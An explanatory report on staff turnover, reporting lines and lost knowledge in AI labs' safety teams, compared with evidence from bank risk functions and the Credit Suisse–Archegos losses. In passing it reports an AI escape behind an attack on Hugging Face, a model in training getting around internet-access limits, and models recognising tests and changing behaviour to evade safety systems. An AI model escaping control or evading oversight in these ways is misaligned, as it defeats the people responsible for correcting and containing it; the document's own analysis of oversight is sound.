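The main argument for embedding risk staff in research and product teams is that they learn about problems sooner. Someone who works beside the engineers hears about a design choice while it is still easy to change, and understands the system better than a reviewer who receives a finished model and a summary. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them. Many security teams have moved closer to the engineers for this reason. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

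Supporters of a separate team worry that specialists will miss risks that span their fields. If one expert finds a model fairly good at hacking and another finds it fairly good at improving itself, each result may be acceptable alone but not in combination, so somebody has to be responsible for considering them together. A separate team is also easier to hold to account, because regulators, reporters and the company's own staff know whose decision it was. Its members are less likely to depend for pay and promotion on the people whose launch they are judging.

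A single reorganisation can scatter a separate safety team and its knowledge. Specialists embedded in product teams are less exposed to this, but when one leaves, her replacement may have only product engineers to learn from.

Much of the disagreement goes away once where people sit is treated separately from whom they report to. Nearly all the benefits that Chen and Brockman described come from working alongside the engineers, while the risk to independence comes mostly from the reporting line. A company could seat its risk staff in the research teams while someone outside research sets their pay, hears their objections and takes those objections to the board. In July 2026 OpenAI changed both the seating and the reporting line at once, and Chen's reasons support the change in seating much better than the change in reporting.

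OpenAI's record that summer doesn't show which structure works better. The escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face went on for months before anyone caught it, and for at least part of that time Preparedness had its own head. In early August, after he had moved, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made that decision, so the slowdown is weak evidence for the new arrangement, but it does show that the company still acted on a test result after the change.

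### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Two resignations from Anthropic drew wide attention in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote that it had been hard to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

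These departures are weak evidence about the stability of Anthropic's safety teams. One person led a single team, and the other was a researcher whose warning got much more attention than his position would suggest. Anthropic has also gained experienced people from OpenAI. Leike joined in 2024, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had led alignment work, although Schulman left within months. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, followed them in January 2026. When safety staff move between competitors, the field keeps their general skill at testing models, but their old employer loses what they knew about its systems.

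The public evidence on Google DeepMind covers researchers as a whole. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a run of senior exits, low morale and frustration at a shift from open-ended science towards products. In August 2026 the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped back from running the lab day to day. That could matter to a safety team as much as a resignation within the team, if his successor is less familiar with its past warnings.

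Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence group, and several soon left, some for OpenAI. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two co-founders quit within 24 hours in February 2026, leaving the company with half of its original founders. At least five other staff announced their departures that week. Musk said he had reorganised the company and that this "required parting ways with some people". These departures are not specific to safety staff, so they do not show how long safety staff stay.

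Teams that keep their people rarely make the news. A lack of reports about the safety staff at DeepMind or Meta could mean that those teams are stable, or that fewer reporters cover them.

### From a list of exits to a turnover rate

Calculating a turnover rate requires a count of the people who stayed, which a list of departures leaves out. The best available count for OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August, a loss of roughly 47% within months. Kokotajlo said the exits were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

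Turnover was much lower in the rest of the company. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* counted departures among the employees who signed an open letter in November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman. Most of OpenAI's employees signed it. Of the 702 signatories, 41 had left by September 2024, or about 6%. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about two people instead of 14.

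Neither figure is exact. Kokotajlo was estimating from memory and had left because he had lost confidence in the company. Many of the researchers and executives who later resigned had not signed the letter, so a count based on it misses some important departures. But OpenAI had only about 770 employees at the time, and even if all of the roughly 68 who did not sign had left, the company's loss would have been about 14%. That is less than a third of the figure for AGI safety, a gap too large for the sample to explain.

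Heavy losses in a small team can also barely change a company-wide figure. Fourteen people are less than 2% of 770, so a company could lose half of its AGI safety researchers and still truthfully report that nearly all of its employees had stayed. The 2024 figure can't serve as a normal rate for safety teams, though, because it covers one group at one company in the months after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive.

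Only company-wide data are available for later years. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to measure the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. Nolan reports growth figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The table combines the two sources and converts two-year retention into yearly turnover by assuming the same chance of leaving each year, so Anthropic's 80% becomes 1 − √0.80, or about 11%. The last column shows what growth alone would do to the workforce.

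| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly turnover | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) | Share of those staff with under a year's service if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 152% | 60% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 27% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 97% | 49% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | No figure | No figure |

The retention figures cover people who joined by about 2023, before competition for researchers was most intense, and Meta's figure covers the whole company. Even so, they are well below the 30% in the earlier examples.

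Growth makes lists of exits longer even when employees are no more likely to leave. If a company doubles in size every year and always loses 10% of its staff, the number of leavers also doubles every year. Growth also reduces the share of staff who remember past decisions. Anthropic has the best retention in the table and, very probably, the newest workforce. At its rate of growth, only about 16% of its research and engineering staff would have been there two years earlier, even if nobody had ever left. For an oversight team, this may be a bigger problem than turnover, because the few people who remember why a rule exists have to explain it to many newcomers.

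Hires per departure, another popular measure, reflects both growth and turnover, so a hiring freeze would sharply lower it even if departures didn't rise. Zeki found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Turnover can be calculated from the growth rate and the ratio of hires to departures. If a company starts the year with 100 staff, grows by g people and hires r people for each one who leaves, then g/(r − 1) people leave. This gives about 21 leavers per 100 staff for OpenAI (97/4.7) and about 7 for Anthropic (152/21). Both are fairly close to the rates implied by SignalFire's retention data.

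However, SignalFire's own ratios are far lower. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI. Combined with Zeki's growth rate, the Anthropic figure would mean that about 90 of every 100 staff left each year, which is incompatible with 80% retention over two years. SignalFire and Zeki must be counting different people or different periods, so comparing their ratios is unwise. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so its data may not include the heads of safety teams.

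Publicity and internal moves also cause trouble, as DeepMind's AlphaFold team illustrates. The team built the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its leaders won a share of a Nobel Prize for it. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left the company. Nolan calls the losses heavy, but over five years they work out at about 11% a year, nearly the same as for DeepMind as a whole. Internal moves, which that rate doesn't count, were the more serious loss. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the authors to other projects within the past year.

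Some people also come back. Weng left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), was about to rejoin it in the summer of 2026 to work on AI that improves itself. The company would regain her knowledge of its early safety work, but she would not return as head of safety.

### Why people said they left

Disagreement gets the most attention as a reason for leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Coxon objected to the race between companies. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, objected more narrowly to its plans to put advertising in a chatbot to which people confide their medical fears and relationship problems. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture when he resigned in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI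 safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Limits on publishing have helped drive out some researchers. Brundage gave them as one of his reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. In 2025, DeepMind introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers. Zeki's analysts think this may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions, but they observed only that the two changes happened at about the same time.

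AI researchers in general often move for better pay or new ventures. Sutskever and Weng both went on to found companies. Axios reports that some researchers receive offers that are hard to refuse, while others want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Researchers also care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds. A higher salary might keep someone who is leaving for money, but not someone who wants to publish or thinks the company is reckless.

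Dismissals are the hardest departures to interpret. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow sexual content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

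Public statements probably make disagreement look like a more common reason for leaving than it is, because people who leave for a better salary have little reason to explain why publicly. But even a few departures over disagreement can change a team more than the turnover rate suggests. If the people most worried about a launch resign, those who remain will be more comfortable with it on average, and newcomers will hear fewer objections. Kokotajlo warned in 2024 that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most of its people already think.

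## What happens to safety work when its staff leave a lab

When a head of safety resigns, the company keeps her files and still owes her team whatever it promised them. But someone has to interpret the files, hold the company to its promises and pursue the concerns she left unresolved, and she may not be free to help. Most of the evidence again comes from OpenAI, because its former staff have written so much about why they left.

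### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem its new Superalignment team was working on. The team never got that share, according to a *Fortune* report that Obsolete's *End of an Era* described in October 2024.

The pledge's wording was open to interpretation. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not what it acquired later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would shrink to 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four. The pledge also had no yearly timetable, so OpenAI could have delivered very little at first and said that the rest would follow, and the team lasted only about 10 months of the four-year period.

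At first the team had an unusually strong advocate in Sutskever, one of its two heads, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, and he lost his board seat after Altman returned. He never went back to the office, according to Obsolete, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Leike probably had to advocate for the team largely alone during its last six months. In posts quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he wrote that he had been at odds with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities "for quite some time".

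After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, OpenAI folded their Superalignment team into its wider research. This made it hard to say what would count as keeping the company's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment. Researchers across the company could do some alignment work alongside other projects, and OpenAI could count their computing towards the 20%. To check the pledge, a board member or journalist would need to know how much computing power the company had in July 2023 and what counted as alignment research.

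The shortfall began while both heads were still in their posts, so their departures did not cause it. The shortfall may even have contributed to Leike's decision to leave. But the departures removed the two people with the best reason to keep asking for it to be made up.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 releases. Someone who has done both is likely to know which results tend to be ambiguous and which of the framework's rules are hard to apply. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so others may have to decide which of those rules to keep.

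After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson considered himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This is largely because OpenAI more than doubled its staff, to about 1,700, in the eleven months after November 2023.

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable. His examples included the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Press summaries of the essay differ on whether an alarm reached staff, but all report that an automatic safeguard failed.

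To learn from its mistakes, an organisation must also survive them. Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had warned of a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, companies need to get much closer to perfection at the first attempt.

A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI labs to have layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He thought they should learn how from industries that already work this way. He never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in nuclear power, finance or airports, according to Il Post's *Cosa ha raccontato il responsabile della sicurezza di OpenAI* (2026). "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety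 staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

This is one employee's recollection of his colleagues, and a company of OpenAI's size may have employed such people elsewhere. But if he is right, OpenAI's problem is partly that it never had this knowledge, and it would not gain it by keeping its existing staff for longer. OpenAI would have to hire people from those industries and give them enough authority to change how it works.

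Their experience might not transfer completely. Backup layers work best when they fail independently. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous event in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. If the same trick defeats both, the second adds no protection. Unlike a reactor, a model may try to get past its safety systems by recognising a test and changing its behaviour. Robinson raised this problem himself, and therefore also called for a new science of alignment before companies build significantly stronger models.

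In reply, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had cancelled the launch of a version of Astra that failed its safety tests, so its process could still stop a release. The reply, as Constantin reports it, addresses Robinson's worry about weak safeguards more directly than his point about who designs them.

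Staff who know what is wrong at an organisation can lack the time to act on it, so it is not clear that OpenAI would have made better use of Robinson's judgement if he had stayed. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for radical changes, but wrote that he and his colleagues were working so hard that they seldom had time even to consider any.

### Concerns that change hands

When someone leaves a safety team, a colleague may take over her unresolved concerns. This is more likely to work if the colleague knows the people who have to fix the problems.

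Ali and co-authors (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that frequent reorganisations made it hard for these workers to find the knowledge they needed and maintain the relationships their work depended on, and that raising an ethical problem carried considerable personal risk.

These two findings probably reinforce each other. Suppose a safety researcher gets an engineering manager to promise to fix a weak filter after the next launch. If the company then reassigns the manager, the researcher has to make the case again to someone who has made no such promise and may see her as an obstacle. She would be taking the same personal risk a second time and may decide not to, so the concern can disappear without anyone rejecting it. Interviews are good for finding such problems, but they can't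 establish how many concerns companies drop because of them.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and its AGI Readiness team closed, he had time to arrange a handover. He told colleagues that the economic research group would move under the company's new chief economist and that the rest of his staff would join other teams. He was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team, and offered to meet people before he left.

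That was a fairly careful handover, but OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, the team that received Brundage's projects, about 16 months later. The team's head, Achiam, left the company in July 2026, by which time Brundage had also gone. The work may well have continued elsewhere in OpenAI, but anyone who wanted to know why Brundage had started a project would probably have had to ask a former employee.

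Dismissals leave even less time to hand over work. When OpenAI fired the researcher Tomek Korbak in autumn 2026, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A company may have good security reasons for removing someone at once, but an outside investigator then loses the person who knows what she has asked for and which requests are unanswered.

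### The price of speaking after leaving

Former staff can still warn the public, advise their successors or correct a misleading account if they are free to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, or shares they had already earned. For many, those shares were most of their pay. According to Obsolete, the practice dated from at least 2019 and became public only because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper of Vox.

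OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms for departing staff in 2024. Until then, the terms affected technical corrections as well as public criticism. A former tester who thought that a new safety report left out an old problem would have had to decide whether pointing it out was worth risking her savings. The terms also distort the historical record, because a lack of complaints from people who left between 2019 and 2024 is weak evidence that they had none.

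Money can keep people who leave a lab silent, and it can also discredit those who speak. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers online said that people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Others answered that people without savings rarely dare to speak, and that a speaker's wealth does not make her statement false. Disclosure would help readers judge a leaver's motives, but they would still need evidence about the company's safeguards to judge whether she was right.

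### The dismissals of October 2026

The old exit terms applied to people who had left, but a dispute that began in October 2026 was over what safety staff could say to outsiders while they still worked at OpenAI. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

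OpenAI said that day that the three researchers it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company later added that each had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported, but it did not publish details of what the three had done.

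A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they denied leaking information or going beyond their jobs. They also gave individual accounts on social media.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
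| Mikita Balesni | Tested alignment; helped investigate the Hugging Face attack; worked with other companies on monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details and consulted his managers |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

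The two sides' accounts may be less contradictory than they look. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for how he dealt with METR without objecting to any safety concern he raised, since a researcher with a reasonable view about safety can still break a reasonable rule about confidential information. Whether he broke one depends on what the rules were at the time. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. If so, Korbak may have been following what he took to be normal practice while others thought he was breaking a rule.

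Achiam, who had left OpenAI by then, took a middle position. According to 爱范儿, he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the type of information. His criticism is persuasive because OpenAI's statements could describe either giving away a valuable training method or telling an investigator too much about an incident that the company had asked her to investigate. An employer may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the details, but outsiders then have little basis for accepting its account over the researchers'.

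Korbak and colleagues also claimed that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and they did not say how many people had stopped speaking. But the effect they describe does not depend on whether the dismissals were fair. If employees can't tell which conversation with an evaluator led to a dismissal, cautious employees will talk to evaluators less, even when the company wants them to. Clear written rules would reduce this problem even if OpenAI never explained the three cases.

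On 12 September, Altman had also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Less than three weeks later, the company dismissed its main technical contact for one of these evaluators. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

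This promise, unlike the promise of computing power, has beneficiaries outside OpenAI who can complain if the company breaks it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. An evaluator in its position has to consider whether complaining publicly would put its access at risk.

### Looking for a failure that lost knowledge caused

There seems to be no documented case of a safety failure at an AI lab that happened because someone with the necessary knowledge had left. To show that a departure caused a failure, an investigator would have to find that a former employee knew about a weakness, that her successors did not, and that they would have prevented the failure if they had known. Otherwise, the company might have known about the weakness and accepted it.

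OpenAI's safety teams had been through so many changes that turnover could plausibly have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. But Robinson, who had good reason to explain what had gone wrong, blamed speed and company culture. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined internal records and described the scale of the attack and how the agents behaved. Their report called the investigation "brief", according to NPR. Even a longer technical investigation might not have covered who designed the safeguards that failed and whether those people still worked at OpenAI.

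Anthropic admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its safety protections, 爱范儿 reports. Nobody can attribute the error to turnover without knowing who made the change and what they had been told. A newcomer could make this kind of mistake after the person who understood a setting had left, but experienced staff also make configuration errors, and Anthropic appears to keep its employees longer than its main competitors do.

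Departures and failures may also have a common cause. A company that rushes its launches could both drive away its most cautious staff and make more mistakes. The failures would then follow the departures even if the people who left took no essential knowledge with them. Leike's resignation fits this pattern, since he said he left after a long disagreement about the company's priorities.

The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that turnover is harmless. People who never learned about a weakness cannot report that they lacked this information, and the only person who could point it out may be working elsewhere under a confidentiality agreement. Without a proven case, claims about AI labs have to rest on the plausibility of the mechanism and on evidence from other industries. Investigators could gather better evidence with little effort by asking, after each serious incident, who had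 understood the failed safeguard and when they had last worked on it.

### What other organisations gain

People who leave a lab take much of what they know to their next job. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024, a loss of roughly 30% a year, though the count may include some people twice. But several of those who left founded other AI companies. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, for example, started Anthropic with other former colleagues. The News International notes that another former OpenAI employee, Geoffrey Irving, became chief scientist of the UK's AI institute.

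Labs also gain knowledge when they hire, as OpenAI did with the three dismissed researchers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a competitor, before he joined OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an evaluator, where he was one of the first to notice that models had begun to recognise when someone was testing them. Wang had been an intern at OpenAI in 2019 and then led a team at the UK institute, a government body, before returning in 2025.

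When safety staff change employers, the field as a whole benefits, not just the new employer, because methods can be copied. If a tester teaches her colleagues a technique before she leaves, both her old and new organisations can use it. Publishing the technique spreads it further. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper with people across the industry on monitoring a model's written reasoning, so that any lab could learn from it. Brundage left partly to work on problems that affect the whole industry.

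Leaving can be good for safety overall, especially when a researcher moves from a company that ignores her work to an evaluator or institute that will use it. The benefit is smaller if her new employer can't get access to the models she knows how to test, or if she joins a competitor that keeps its methods secret.

Some knowledge does not spread at all. At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why its Astra models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Now that he has left, he can't use what he learned to help OpenAI, and he can't use it to help anyone else as long as OpenAI treats it as confidential.

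## What bank failures and bank data show about weak or changing risk functions

Nobody seems to have traced a failure at an AI lab to knowledge lost when staff left, partly because there have been few failures to investigate. Banks offer much better evidence. Most large banks have a chief risk officer, who leads the risk function and is supposed to challenge the business units. Publicly traded US banks must name their top executives and report their pay in annual filings. Banks' losses are measured in dollars, and when a big bank gets into serious trouble, its regulator or board often publishes a long account of why.

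Researchers can compare many banks going through the same crisis, and published inquiries describe what happened inside individual banks. The comparisons mostly measure how strong a bank's risk function is rather than how often its staff change, so much of the evidence about turnover has to come from the inquiries.

### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company yearly on six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The two pay measures stand in for the officer's power, which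 outsiders can't observe. The last two facts are whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

They then compared the scores with "tail risk", defined as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across all companies and years. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical method. These differences are relative, so even the largest corresponds to an average fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7% on those worst days.

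A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, without the officer making any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, and still found the link. But after a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result, though the two researchers accept that the explanations are very hard to separate.

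Having a chief risk officer was not enough. Only 40% of the companies had one in 1994, while all of them did by 2008, in the middle of the worst banking crisis for decades. By then, the companies differed in the officer's seniority and pay, and in how attentive the board was.

The chief risk officer's reporting line may matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) used 2006 governance data on 372 US banks. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. The likely reason is that a chief executive who wants growth has reason to overrule a subordinate who wants to limit it.

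Most of the other risk arrangements that Aebi and colleagues examined made no clear difference, and banks with more independent boards did no better or even did worse. When researchers test many features of governance, one or two may look important by chance, so the result on reporting lines deserves less confidence than if Aebi and colleagues had tested reporting lines alone. They also point out that a strong risk officer can look like a bad investment during a boom, because shareholders earn less than they would at a more reckless competitor.

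Neither study measured how long the risk officer had been in the job. A bank that hired a new one every year could score as well as a bank that kept the same person for a decade, provided every officer was senior and well paid. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between changes of chief executive and tail risk, but that is weak evidence about risk officers, whose work depends more on knowing where the weak spots are.

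### Do banks forget their losses?

Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, argued that banks gradually forget how to lend well in the years between crises. After a run of bad loans, loan officers know which warning signs they missed and which loan terms protected the bank. Over time, some of these officers leave or are promoted, newcomers who have never seen a wave of bad loans replace them, and those who stay lose some of their skill. The bank becomes worse at telling weak borrowers from sound ones, so it lends more freely until the next bust.

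Good years also make this harder for managers to notice. A bank judges its loan officers largely by how their loans turn out. When hardly any loans are failing, a careless officer looks as good as a careful one. Regulators and investors have the same difficulty judging the bank as a whole.

To test the idea, Berger and Udell used about 203,000 yearly observations of individual US banks between 1980 and 2000. For each one, they counted the years since the bank's reserves against bad loans had peaked relative to its lending, looking back up to ten years. Each extra year was associated with business lending growth about 0.5 percentage points faster. Five years after the peak, a bank's business lending would be growing about 2.65 points faster, a large difference given average growth of 6.5%. The pattern held for banks of every size and in both decades. It also held after they controlled for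 anything that affected all banks in the same year, so a booming economy can't explain it.

Berger and Udell's other tests gave their hypothesis weaker support. If loan officers were mistaking risky borrowers for safe ones, banks should also have been charging those borrowers too little. The smallest banks lowered their loan prices by about 0.05 percentage points for each year since the last bust, but prices at large banks hardly changed. The Federal Reserve regularly surveyed senior managers at about 60 large banks, and they did not report relaxing their standards as the last bust receded. Berger and Udell suggest that these managers may not have intended the change, or may have been trying to offset it.

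For the question of turnover, the study's more serious weakness is that it did not count who left. It measured the time since the last bust, and a bank that kept all its loan officers for ten years could show the same pattern if they had become complacent, as drug companies seem to do after a serious error. Berger and Udell accept that over-optimism could contribute alongside fading memory. Their results are good evidence that lending grows faster as losses become more distant, but much weaker evidence that departures are the reason.

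US financial firms that lost the most in the 1998 crisis also tended to do worse in the next one, which suggests that painful memories don't protect a bank. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) studied 347 firms that existed both in 1998, when Russia's debt default set off a panic in financial markets, and in 2006. For every percentage point of share value that a firm lost in 1998, it lost another 0.66 points, at an annual rate, between July 2007 and December 2008. By the end of 2009, 7.5% of the firms had failed. The chance of failure was about 5 percentage points higher for a firm whose 1998 return had been one standard deviation worse.

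The firms that did badly in both crises tended to have more debt, rely more on short-term borrowing and grow faster. Fahlenbrach and colleagues concluded that these firms did badly because of how they made their money, and that a bad year did not persuade them to change. About 43% of the firms had the same chief executive in 2006 as in 1998, but this made no significant difference to the result. One of them was Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive told a reporter "We learned a ton in '98" in March 2008, six months before the bank collapsed.

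The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Nine years is long enough for the lessons of 1998 to fade, as Berger and Udell would predict. But fading memory alone should have left the firms hurt most in 1998 about as careful as everyone else, and they did worse. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than others over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster, even in the first two years, when the crisis was still fresh. These banks seem to have remembered the crisis but kept a business that was profitable most of the time, and retaining experienced staff would probably not have changed that.

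### Credit Suisse and Archegos

A senior executive at Credit Suisse told Fahlenbrach or a colleague that the bank had done relatively well in the 2007–08 crisis because it had learned a lot in 1998. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, which invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. A committee of the bank's directors hired a law firm to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which came out of that investigation, draws on more than 80 interviews and describes in detail who held which job and what they knew.

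Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos when a share rose and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. Archegos also had to leave a deposit, called margin, in case it could not pay. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to lower the standard margin on its swaps to 7.5%, from an average of 20%. The deposit was fixed in dollars when each swap began, so it offered less protection as prices rose. On a $100 million position, for example, Archegos would deposit $7.5 million. If the shares rose to $150 million and Archegos withdrew its gains, the same deposit would cover a fall of only 5%.

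Two groups of risk staff monitored the account. Prime Services Risk, a unit inside the business, set the margins and dealt with the client. A credit risk department, independent of the business, set limits on the bank's potential losses. These groups correspond to the first two of the three lines that banks use to divide responsibility for risk.

In February 2020, the head of the risk unit inside the business died in an accident. The traders left Archegos's credit risk entirely to his unit, so his job mattered a great deal even though he was not the bank's chief risk officer. The bank replaced him with a man who had worked there for 20 years, 13 of them in sales and marketing on one of its trading platforms, and who had never held a risk job. The new head had also looked after Archegos as a client for several years, and he remained its main contact after he moved.

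This helped continuity in one way, since he knew both the bank and the client well. But his experience was in keeping clients happy, and he now had to demand money from one of them. The unit had already lost so many senior people that he was its only managing director in the United States, and he had to learn the job mostly from his juniors. Credit Suisse's committee accepted that managers can move successfully from business roles to risk roles, but thought a marketing role was unlikely to have prepared him for this job.

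The team became less senior and less experienced, although its size barely changed. It had nine people in the United States in January 2017 and eight in January 2021. All nine were vice presidents or above in 2017, but by 2021 two of the eight were junior associates, and most of those with senior titles had less experience than their predecessors. One witness called the process "juniorization". The analyst who covered Archegos for the unit monitored about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in his previous job.

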